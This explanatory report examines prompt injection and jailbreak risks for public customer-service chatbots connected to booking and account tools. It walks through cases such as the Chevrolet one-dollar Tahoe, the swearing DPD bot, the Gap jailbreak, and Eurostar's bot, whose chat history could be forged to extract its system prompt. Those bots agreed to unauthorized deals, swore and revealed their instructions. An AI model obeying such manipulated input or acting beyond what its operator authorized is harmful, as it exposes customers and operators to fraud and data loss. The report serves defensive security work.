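# Prompt injection and jailbreaking risks for public, unauthenticated LLM agents that can call booking and account APIs

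## Why an anonymous chatbot with live tools is a different security problem

A customer-service agent is a language model that a company has connected to its own software so that it can look up and change records as well as write replies. Airlines, hotels, shops and social networks run such agents on their websites, phone lines and support addresses. The company that deploys the agent and owns the systems behind it is called the operator. Some operators require users to log in, while others let anyone start a conversation. A conversation is an anonymous session if the system has not verified who is typing or calling.

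An ordinary public website limits strangers to a fixed set of forms and buttons, while an agent with live tools turns their free text into operations on booking and account systems. In 2026, attackers used this route to take over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address, as Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*.

### One message, from the chat window to the database

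Salesforce demonstrates its Agentforce customer-service agents with a fictitious resort called Coral Cloud. Suppose a guest opens the resort's chat window and asks to move Saturday's kayaking trip to Sunday.

The operator's software sends that sentence to the model as part of a longer text. The text begins with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions about tone, topics and rules) and a description of the tools the model may use. The conversation history comes next, which the software has to include in every call because the model keeps no memory between calls. The guest's new message goes at the end.

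The model continues this text with either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "move booking 4417 to Sunday". Conventional software passes the tool call to an API (application programming interface), through which programs access the booking system. The API makes the change and returns a result. The software then adds the result to the text and runs the model again to write the reply the guest sees.

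The model writes requests and other software executes them, so the model never accesses the database directly. Many of these requests are harmless lookups. Others are state-changing actions, which alter something such as a booking, a price, an email address or a payment. The API is the last place where the operator can stop a bad one. A server-side check is a rule that the software behind the tool enforces regardless of what the model has written.

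### Instructions and data in one stream

The system prompt, the history, the guest's message and the tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from values so that the database engine can never interpret the visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far.

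Developers can label untrusted parts of the input, run a detector over it, or train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and he thinks it quite possible that developers will never fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the same design, in which agents generally combine trusted developer instructions and outside data in a single input.

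Prompt injection exploits that mixing. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a database field. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The equivalent at Coral Cloud would be an instruction in the "special requests" field of a booking.

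A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its training or its operator's rules forbid. It overlaps with direct injection, and sources define the terms differently. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the adversary, who is a third party in the first and the user in the second. The security foundation OWASP uses a wider definition of prompt injection that includes the user's own input, according to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A stranger using a public booking agent can attempt both a jailbreak and a prompt injection in one message.

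Operators respond with guardrails, which are filters, classifiers or rules around the model that block unwanted inputs, outputs or tool calls. Researchers usually grade them by attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Guardrails that rely on wording have a long record of failure. SecurityWeek's *Beware* describes a 2023 public contest in which more than 34,500 people tried to extract a secret from a chatbot with ten levels of protection, and 17% got past the last level. That chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, so the figure is dated, but the usual set-up is still a general-purpose model with a company's instructions and filters around it.

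Guardrails can't replace authentication and authorization, the two controls that account security normally relies on, because even a filter that catches every suspicious phrase can't determine whose booking it is. Authentication establishes who someone is, for instance by emailing a short-lived, one-time code to the address on the booking and asking the guest to enter it. Authorization decides what that person may see or do, such as moving her own kayaking trip but not another guest's.

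Missing authorization leads to an old kind of flaw called a confused deputy, in which someone gets a program with broad rights to do what they have no right to do themselves. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes an agent under prompt injection this way, because it holds the user's authority while an attacker's data steers it. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit the damage when the deputy is a language model.

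### The logged-in assistant and the anonymous agent compared

Aljumaily and colleagues describe the deputy as holding the *user's* authority. That is right for an assistant that someone has logged in to but usually wrong for a public chatbot, and most of the other differences between the two result from this.

According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an internal agent acts under the identity of the employee using it, while a service agent used by a customer acts under its own identity. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a default similar to the employee case, in which an agent runs as the logged-in user who invoked it, though a "Public" setting opens access to guests as well. A guest has no account for the tools to use, so they have to run under one of the operator's. In Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, Microsoft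 warns builders about opening an agent to anyone with the link, and separately warns them when tools run on the builder's credentials instead of the end user's. An anonymous agent with live tools will tend to trigger both warnings.

An authorization check also has less reliable information to use when the user is anonymous. A login creates a session record before the conversation begins, and nothing anyone types afterwards can alter it. Without a login, the system has only the user's claims, such as a surname, booking reference or email address, any of which may come from a discarded boarding pass or a leaked customer list.

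Anonymity also changes who attacks whom. With a logged-in assistant, the victim is normally the user, and the attacker is a third party who has planted text where the assistant will find it. A customer who attacks her own session gains little, because the tools run with rights she already has. With an anonymous agent, the person typing may be the attacker, and the victim may be the operator or another customer, who is absent from the conversation and cannot notice anything odd in it. Third parties can still plant instructions, so a public agent can be attacked from both directions. *StakeBench*, the test suite in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), sorts attacks on web-browsing agents by whether they harm the user, the seller or the platform. Over 3,168 attacked runs, attacks on sellers were the most likely to succeed, and one compromised run typically harmed more than one party.

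Salesforce advises operators to have the agent ask for confirmation before it changes any data. This protects an honest user from a planted instruction or a mistake by the model, but it does nothing against an attacker who is the one using the chatbot, because the attacker will confirm the change.

An anonymous attacker whose attempt fails can open a new window and try again, whereas the operator can suspend a logged-in attacker's account, and opening another may take a new phone number or payment card. Anonymity also makes abuse harder to trace. David C advises operators to log the model's input and output, its tool use and its API calls, because attackers have to refine their methods and their failed tool calls may reveal them early. This advice also applies to anonymous sessions, but the operator gets a network address, which a VPN can replace, instead of an account. The operator may therefore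 be unable to tell whether five hundred suspicious conversations came from one person.

### One service account for every visitor

A service account is a login that belongs to a piece of software. If the public agent has one, every visitor's tool calls reach the API under that same login. The API receives the same request to move a booking whether it comes from the guest who made the booking or from someone who guessed its number.

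If the API accepts any booking number from the chatbot's account, only the chat can prevent one guest from accessing another's booking. The system prompt may tell the model to ask for a surname first, and the model may do so, but authorization still depends on a conversation in which the attacker writes half the messages.

A user can get an agent to take an unauthorized action without any clever wording. In a Salesforce training exercise, the learner adds a verification step to questions about support cases but not to order cancellation, and the agent then cancels an order without asking who the customer is. According to the exercise, cancellation should always require authentication. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* puts purchases, appointments and account changes in the same class, as private actions, and makes clear that the operator is responsible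 for configuring authentication.

The remedy is to have the software behind the tool carry the check. Salesforce works through an example in which a shopper asks about an order. The agent's verification tool emails a one-time code. When the shopper returns the right code, the tool stores that customer's ID in a session variable, which the shopper's messages cannot set. The shopper also gives an order number. The lookup software then

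1. fetches the customer record that matches the stored ID, and returns an error if the ID is empty or matches nobody;
2. fetches the orders that belong to that customer;
3. returns the one among them with the number the shopper gave.

Even if an attacker manipulates the model into looking up a stranger's order, the lookup finds nothing, because it searches only the verified customer's orders. The Coral Cloud demonstration in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) follows the same pattern. All guests can use the tools for activity details and the weather, but a filter reserves the booking tools for sessions in which the "verified" variable is set. The booking tool also takes its customer ID from the verification step, so guests can book only for themselves.

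These protections depend on how well the operator verifies the customer. The code has to go to an address the operator already held. For less sensitive actions, Salesforce also allows a weaker method that asks for an email address and a private detail about the customer, which a determined impostor may know. Still, when a code is required, an attacker has to get into the customer's email rather than just persuade the model, and companies have decades of experience with that problem.

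David C relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent in an anonymous session could then do only what a stranger can do on the public website, and after verification it could do only what that one customer can do.

### What free retries are worth

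Suppose each attempt at fooling the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a realistic *p*, there is a public contest by the security firm Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula turns such rates into the following chances of at least one success:

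| Chance per try | 5 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In the middle row, if the operator suspends an account after five suspicious tries, the attacker succeeds about 2.5% of the time. With 500 tries without being suspended, the same attacker succeeds about 92% of the time against the same model. The login helps by reducing the number of tries, *n*, though the model is just as easy to fool on each try. This helps less with a weak model, as the bottom row shows, because five tries are already plenty.

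In the email-assistant contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The number varied widely, and some teams needed far fewer. Even five hundred attempts is realistic for an attacker, who can use software to make them.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, and it fails in both directions.

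The formula overstates the danger when some targets are easier to attack than others. In a tougher Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. A mix of easy and hard targets can produce this kind of flattening. If attacks never worked in half the scenarios and worked 9.4% of the time in the rest, the average would be 4.7%, but the success rate could not exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker made. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%. Resending the same prompt is also less effective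 than varying it. On a small open model that complied about half the time, Aljumaily and colleagues found that attempts were close to independent, and estimated 99.6% success after ten attempts, or 94% if the attacker only resent the same prompt.

The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from earlier tries. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. When the attacker had up to 64 tries and could revise the injection based on the agent's responses, the rate rose to 65%, compared with about 27% if the tries were independent. For goals that required changing something in an application, which are more relevant to a booking agent, it was 29%. Kurakin and colleagues used sixteen cooperating AI agents to search for injections against Gemini 4 Argon, with Google's separate filters switched off. The agents broke 13% of scenarios within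 150 queries and 34% within 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, the rate at 320 would have been about 26%. With weaker Gemini models as attackers, the success rate at 150 queries was zero, so *p* depends on the attacker as well as the model under attack.

Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Most of these tests measure indirect injection, in which the model should ignore any instruction it finds. A public agent is supposed to act on what the visitor types, which probably makes manipulation by the visitor harder to recognise. The published rates may therefore understate how often attacks on such agents succeed.

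Attacks now succeed less often per attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. If the attempts behind the 2.0% were independent, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and 500 attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. Simon Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts on one assistant all failed. If those attempts were independent, the result is still statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05% per attempt, or a 22% chance of at least one success in 500. It also doesn't measure what a better attacker who did not take part could do. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which one of them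 could do irreversible damage.

### How much there is to steal

An anonymous chatbot is not necessarily more dangerous than a logged-in assistant. Even an attack with a 92% chance of success can do little harm to a bot that knows only the opening hours and the returns policy. Microsoft describes an agent with authentication switched off as one that can reach only public information and resources. If the operator keeps to that limit, a successful attack mostly causes embarrassment.

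A logged-in assistant, by contrast, may have access to someone's mailbox, files and calendar. CAISI's test attacks on such assistants included forwarding a two-factor authentication code to a stranger, and emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. One such success could easily do more harm than hundreds against a public information bot. Expected loss is the chance of a successful attack times the damage it does, and requiring a login lowers that chance but often raises the damage.

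Recorded incidents are also fewer than the laboratory figures might suggest. OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer clear cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, though the counts would look the same if attackers had found easier targets. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, was among the fastest risers on the list, moving from sixth place to third. This is the risk that a public chatbot's operator controls most directly, since a chatbot that gives opening hours poses a different risk once the operator connects it to the reservation system.

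## Chatbots that could only talk: Chevrolet, DPD, Air Canada and Gap

The best-known chatbot embarrassments date from 2023 and 2024, and most involved bots that could do little except write replies. They are a useful baseline because they show what a stranger can get out of a model before the operator connects it to anything valuable.

### A one-dollar car and a swearing courier

On 16 December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at electric cars on the website of the dealership Chevrolet of Watsonville when a chat window opened, labelled as powered by ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White wanted to see how general the bot was, so he asked it for some Python code, which it wrote. This hardly counts as an attack, since he only asked for something the bot should have declined.

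His screenshots spread from Mastodon to X, and other people came to the site to try their own prompts. In one long chat, the bot appeared to recommend a Ford pickup. Chris Bakke, a former employee of X, got the bot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe SUV for one dollar and announced the purchase to his followers.

The bot came from Fullpath, which sells marketing software to car dealers and had chatbots at several hundred of them. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, first learned of the trouble from an automated alert about unusual traffic, and his team shut the bot down on that dealer's site. Horwitz told Business Insider that the visitors had kept trying for hours and mostly failed. The reporters read some of the logs and agreed that the bot had often refused.

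Fullpath went further in a statement that appears in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. It counted over 3,000 attempts in the weekend and said that its bot had "thwarted every attempt" and never shared dealership data. The screenshots contradict the claim that every attempt failed, unless only attempts to extract data count. The claim about dealership data may well be right, as none of the viral screenshots showed any confidential data. A handful of successes in 3,000 attempts is a rate well below 1%, but it was enough for the screenshots to go viral.

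The dealership did not honour the agreement to sell Bakke the Tahoe (CX Foundation, 2026), which Business Insider noted was not legally binding. The damage was limited to some days of ridicule and the bot being taken offline. Fullpath also released an update that identifies and bans users like Bakke. When The Autopian's writer asked a different dealer's Fullpath bot for a new electric Blazer at the same price, it refused.

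A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was using the chatbot of the parcel delivery company DPD to look for a missing parcel. International Business Times UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* quotes his complaint that the bot could not tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number. He started to amuse himself by asking for a joke and then a poem about how useless the chatbot was, and it provided both. BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that he also asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its dislike of DPD, and that it called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". The chatbot swore when he asked it to, after telling him that it was not allowed to.

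One of the posts about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of its chat, which it had run for some years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, found the bot apparently back online by the following Monday. SecurityWeek reports that some observers doubted DPD's explanation because the output looked like the product of a jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, since an update can drop or weaken an instruction and a customer can then discover this just by asking.

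The chat brought Beauchamp no closer to finding his parcel. Because the bot couldn't look up parcels, it also couldn't send one to a different address, which limited the harm.

### Air Canada and the ordinary question

Air Canada lost money over its chatbot, but not to an attacker. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) doesn't describe anyone tricking the bot. This is easy to miss because lists of chatbot failures, such as CX Foundation's, tend to put the case beside the Chevrolet one, in which someone did trick the bot.

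Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the airline's discounted bereavement fares. The bot replied that someone who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website where Air Canada stated that the discount could not be claimed after travel.

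Moffatt bought a ticket out, then a ticket back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still would not pay, though it says it offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not accept.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Its member Christopher Rivers decided the case in February 2024 as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant has to show that

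- the company owed the claimant a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers called the submission remarkable and wrote that it in effect made the bot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his paraphrase, but *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and other retellings attribute them to the airline. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate. He did not accept the correct page elsewhere on the site as an excuse, because customers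 have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost, as he worked it out. With interest and tribunal fees the total was $812.02. (The individual fares and taxes in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two slips of ten dollars each went against Moffatt.)

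Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. This made no difference to the ruling, because Rivers treated a chatbot's reply exactly like a sentence on a static page.

### What courts and regulators have added

A German court reached a similar result on stricter grounds. Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had a website chatbot that answered visitors' questions and offered them appointments. In April 2025 the bot answered a plain question by saying that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither holds that qualification. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026.

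Aesthetify's defence was more developed than Air Canada's. According to the judgment, published by the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the bot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace why it had produced a particular answer, and that its source material contained no such error. The court replied that a company can act through software without a human decision behind each output, as the Federal Court of Justice had already held for a program that generates contracts. After the complaint, Aesthetify had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The court also took this as proof that the company had controlled the bot all along.

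That reasoning should worry any operator that hopes to argue its chatbot acted autonomously, since anyone who can write a system prompt has the same sort of control. The judgment forbids the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awards the association €260 in costs for its warning letter. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final in June. In another German case, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI search summaries and treated them as Google's own words, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*.

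DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German rulings may form a trend towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for its chatbot's statements even if it took care to prevent errors. The law firm found no similar decision in the United States. But in 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's share of the fault.

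Regulators take the same view. Cooley (2026), another law firm, explains that British guidance on AI agents and consumer law makes the business that deploys the agent responsible, rather than the company that built the model. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2024 that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

A Chinese court ruled in a chatbot developer's favour on a different question. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the bot repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested a court where he could sue. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. City News Service quotes the court's reasoning that an AI has no capacity for civil rights and so cannot make a binding offer. Neither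 side appealed. Gowling WLG describes the court's approach as fault-based and pragmatic about accuracy. The case differs from one against a shop whose bot misdescribed its goods, because Liang sued a chatbot's developer over the answer to a general question.

### When the user tricked the bot

Moffatt asked a sincere question, and as far as the reports show, so did Liang. The questions to Aesthetify's bot were plain questions any patient might ask. None of these rulings therefore settles whether an operator has to stand by a statement that a user tricked its chatbot into making, and DLA Piper's survey mentions no case that does.

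Someone who tricks a chatbot would still struggle to win a claim under existing law. A person who has spent an hour coaxing a bot into a false statement can't claim to have reasonably relied on it, which rules out negligent misrepresentation. A contract claim has a similar problem. A company can be bound by an agent who had no permission to make a deal if the company made it look as though the agent did, which lawyers call apparent authority. But the customer's belief has to be reasonable, and nobody reasonably believes that a dealership has authorised its chatbot to sell new SUVs for a dollar. Common-law courts also generally won't enforce a bargain for someone who knew that the other side's offer was a mistake.

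There is a case for being tougher on operators. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a Syracuse University law journal, argues that courts should apply ordinary agency law and that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says on its behalf. Schneier on Security likewise argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. But the comparison with human staff doesn't help Bakke much, because the dealership would still have had a good defence if strangers had goaded a salesman into agreeing to the same price.

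Disputes are harder to settle when the customer persuades the chatbot without deceiving it. In February 2026 the owner of a British online shop asked for legal advice on Reddit about a customer who had talked the site's chatbot into a 25% discount, haggled it up to 80%, and then placed an order worth more than £8,000. According to dev.ua's retelling of the post, the owner wrote to cancel the order and the customer threatened to sue. The only account is the owner's, and no ruling has come to light. A customer could reasonably believe that a 25% discount was real. That belief is harder to justify at 80%, though shops do hold clearance sales and haggling is not fraud.

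The operator is in a much weaker position when the price is plausible and the customer is honest. Also in 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a man named Giacomelli $27,162.79 for his used BMW. He asked for $28,000, and the bot replied that this "sounds reasonable". The Autopian reports that a sales consultant phoned moments later to withdraw the offer. The dealership said that a human employee's miscommunication had led the bot to mistake the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car for the amount the dealer would pay. According to The Drive, the dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News called, so no court had to decide the matter.

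### One attacker and a dozen shops

By late 2025 customer-service bots were handling more tasks. In a holiday shopping announcement on 25 November, the clothing retailer Gap Inc. (2025) said its digital assistant could help customers with returns, payments and order tracking, so it could do more than talk. Within weeks the assistant was in the news for answering questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

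Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes of The Information first reported the Gap incident. Gap's bot ran on software from Sierra, a start-up valued at $10 billion. Sierra apologised to Gap, and its head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' agents since the previous week. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, she said Sierra's abuse detection intercepted every attempt except the one on Gap, whose guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra corrected the settings, and the bot stayed online.

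This is Sierra's account of its own product, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. A detection system also can't count the attacks it misses, so "all but one" is the best case. The explanation is believable but not very reassuring, because Gap used the same vendor and the same kind of protection as the clients whose agents resisted the attacks, and a wrong setting was enough to defeat it. A vendor with many clients also gives attackers many similar targets, any of which may be misconfigured.

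Many chatbots go off topic even when nobody is attacking them. McLaughlin tried the website chatbots of two software companies, Glean and AutoRabit. Glean's chatbot recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of twenty, then gave medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. AutoRabit's advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose.

The known harm to Gap was again embarrassment, and a competitor, Rezolve Ai (2025), had used the incident in a press release by 18 December. None of the reports mentions an attempt to reach another customer's order or refund. The outcome of such an attempt would have depended on server-side checks, because refunds are a normal topic for a shop's bot and topic restrictions would not have blocked the request.

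### From a promise to a transaction

When a chatbot can only make a promise, the operator has time to refuse to honour it. The Watsonville dealership kept its Tahoe, BMW Toronto phoned to withdraw the offer, and the British shopkeeper wrote to cancel the order. Even Air Canada, which was in the wrong, kept Moffatt's money for fifteen months, until a tribunal ordered it to pay. To collect, the customer had to give a real name, produce the screenshots and argue the case, which someone who has cheated has good reason to avoid.

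If the bot can call a booking or payment tool, its action may be complete before anyone at the company has read the conversation. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* gives an example that involves no attack. A traveller flying to Rome asks for a hotel in Naples, and the bot books a non-refundable one in Naples, Florida. The law firm advises companies to decide in advance what a bot may book, change or cancel, and when a recommendation becomes a binding reservation.

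If an agent completed a fraudulent transaction, the operator would still have the better legal argument, but would have to make it against someone who never logged in. Winning may not undo the damage. If an airline's bot cancels a passenger's seat at a stranger's request, the airline may have resold the seat by the time the passenger reaches the gate.

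## Forged conversation history: Eurostar's chatbot and a test agent that issued an unpaid ticket

An agent that sells tickets needs a record of the conversation, such as which flight the customer chose and whether the payment went through. Often its only record is the transcript that the operator's software resends to the model with every new message. A visitor who can alter the transcript can make it falsely show that the agent has already agreed to something or that the customer has already paid.

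### Who keeps the transcript

Model providers mostly leave developers to manage the transcript. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, describes the service as stateless, so developers send the full history with each request. The earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude. This lets developers write replies themselves, for example to show the model the format they want, but it also means the operator has to make sure the history is genuine. A newer feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and a customer can easily take longer than that to find a credit card.

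Operators can store the transcript on their own server or use a provider's storage feature. They can also avoid storing it by having the visitor's browser keep it and send it back with each message, but then anyone with ordinary web-testing tools can rewrite the transcript before it reaches the server.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 website chatbot plugins. Eight of them, in use on about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking it. A visitor could insert replies that the chatbot had never given and, on seven of the eight, system messages, which models learn to treat as the operator's instructions. The operators were unlikely to notice, because the plugins' dashboards did not show the forged messages.

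The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they just asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. About 55% did when the history included a forged message, and 73% did when the researchers combined the two kinds of forgery.

They also tested forged history against a tool, using their own copy of such a chatbot. The bot could send notifications to a company's staff about certain topics, and the attacker wanted it to send everyone a malicious link instead. Across five OpenAI models, the attack worked in at most 2% of runs when the attacker typed the request as an ordinary visitor, but in 30% to 60% when the request was in a forged system message. A stricter system prompt did not help, as the 60% rate came with the strictest of the three prompts the researchers tried.

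Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are generally harder to fool, but may not be in this way, since a model that reliably follows its operator's instructions will also follow forged ones that arrive under the operator's label. When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, Claude models accepted only a single system message at the start, so a forged one later in the conversation usually caused an error. Anthropic's current models lack that safeguard because they accept system messages partway through and give them the same authority as the first.

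The operator can fix this by keeping the transcript on a server. Alternatively, the server can sign each genuine message with a secret key that the browser never receives, and reject any message whose signature doesn't match. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, the most popular plugin moved its message handling to the server within about two months. The makers of another replied that some of their customers' workflows "rely on the ability to modify messages", and added only a warning to the logs.

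### What Pen Test Partners found at Eurostar

The public chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, used signatures but checked only one of them. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tested the bot under Eurostar's vulnerability reporting programme, and his firm published four findings in December 2025. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his account at length.

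The browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server at every turn. A guardrail checked messages for forbidden content and signed those that passed, but the server verified only the latest message's signature. Donald could therefore end with a harmless message, get a valid signature for it, and rewrite the earlier messages as he liked. The model then received his altered text as trusted context. Checking every signature would have stopped this, provided that each signature also covered the message's author and the conversation it belonged to. Otherwise, a visitor could relabel one of his own signed messages as the bot's.

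Donald's second finding was that, once past the guardrail, he could use prompt injection to obtain the underlying model's name and the system prompt.

The third was in how the website displayed replies. Eurostar had told the model to write in HTML so it could link to help articles, and the chat window inserted this HTML into the page unchanged. Donald got the model to return HTML of his choosing, and an attacker could have used the same method to add a phishing link or a script that would run in the browser. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) points out that Donald could target only himself, because the reply appeared in his own browser. Security specialists call this self-XSS, after cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser as if it were part of the website.

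Finally, the server did not properly verify conversation and message IDs. These were supposed to be long random codes, but the server accepted simple strings that Donald made up. He saw "a clear path" from this flaw to real cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's script would replay in another visitor's chat. He did not test this, and Pen Test Partners did not try to open anyone else's conversation.

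In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the bot "did not have access to other systems" and that no sensitive customer data was at risk because all of it was behind a customer login. This is the company's own assurance, but it is consistent with Donald's findings. He wrote that the prompt injection had not exposed other users' data. Despite its headline, the article doesn't identify any customer who was harmed.

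The two sides also disagreed about how Eurostar handled the report. On 11 June 2025, Pen Test Partners emailed it to the address Eurostar had published for such reports. It wrote again a week later and got no answer to either message. After nearly a month, one of Donald's colleagues used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who referred them to the reporting programme they had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and could find no record of the report. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail, although they had made no threat or demand. Eurostar says it addressed the issues promptly. Pen Test Partners confirmed fixes before publishing, but Donald wrote that he still didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

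### Was it a vulnerability at all?

Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications by attacking them, objected that most of this was not a vulnerability. He argued that a vulnerability requires someone to cross a security boundary, such as the one between two customers' accounts, and to show resulting harm. Donald had not read anyone else's chats or changed any bookings.

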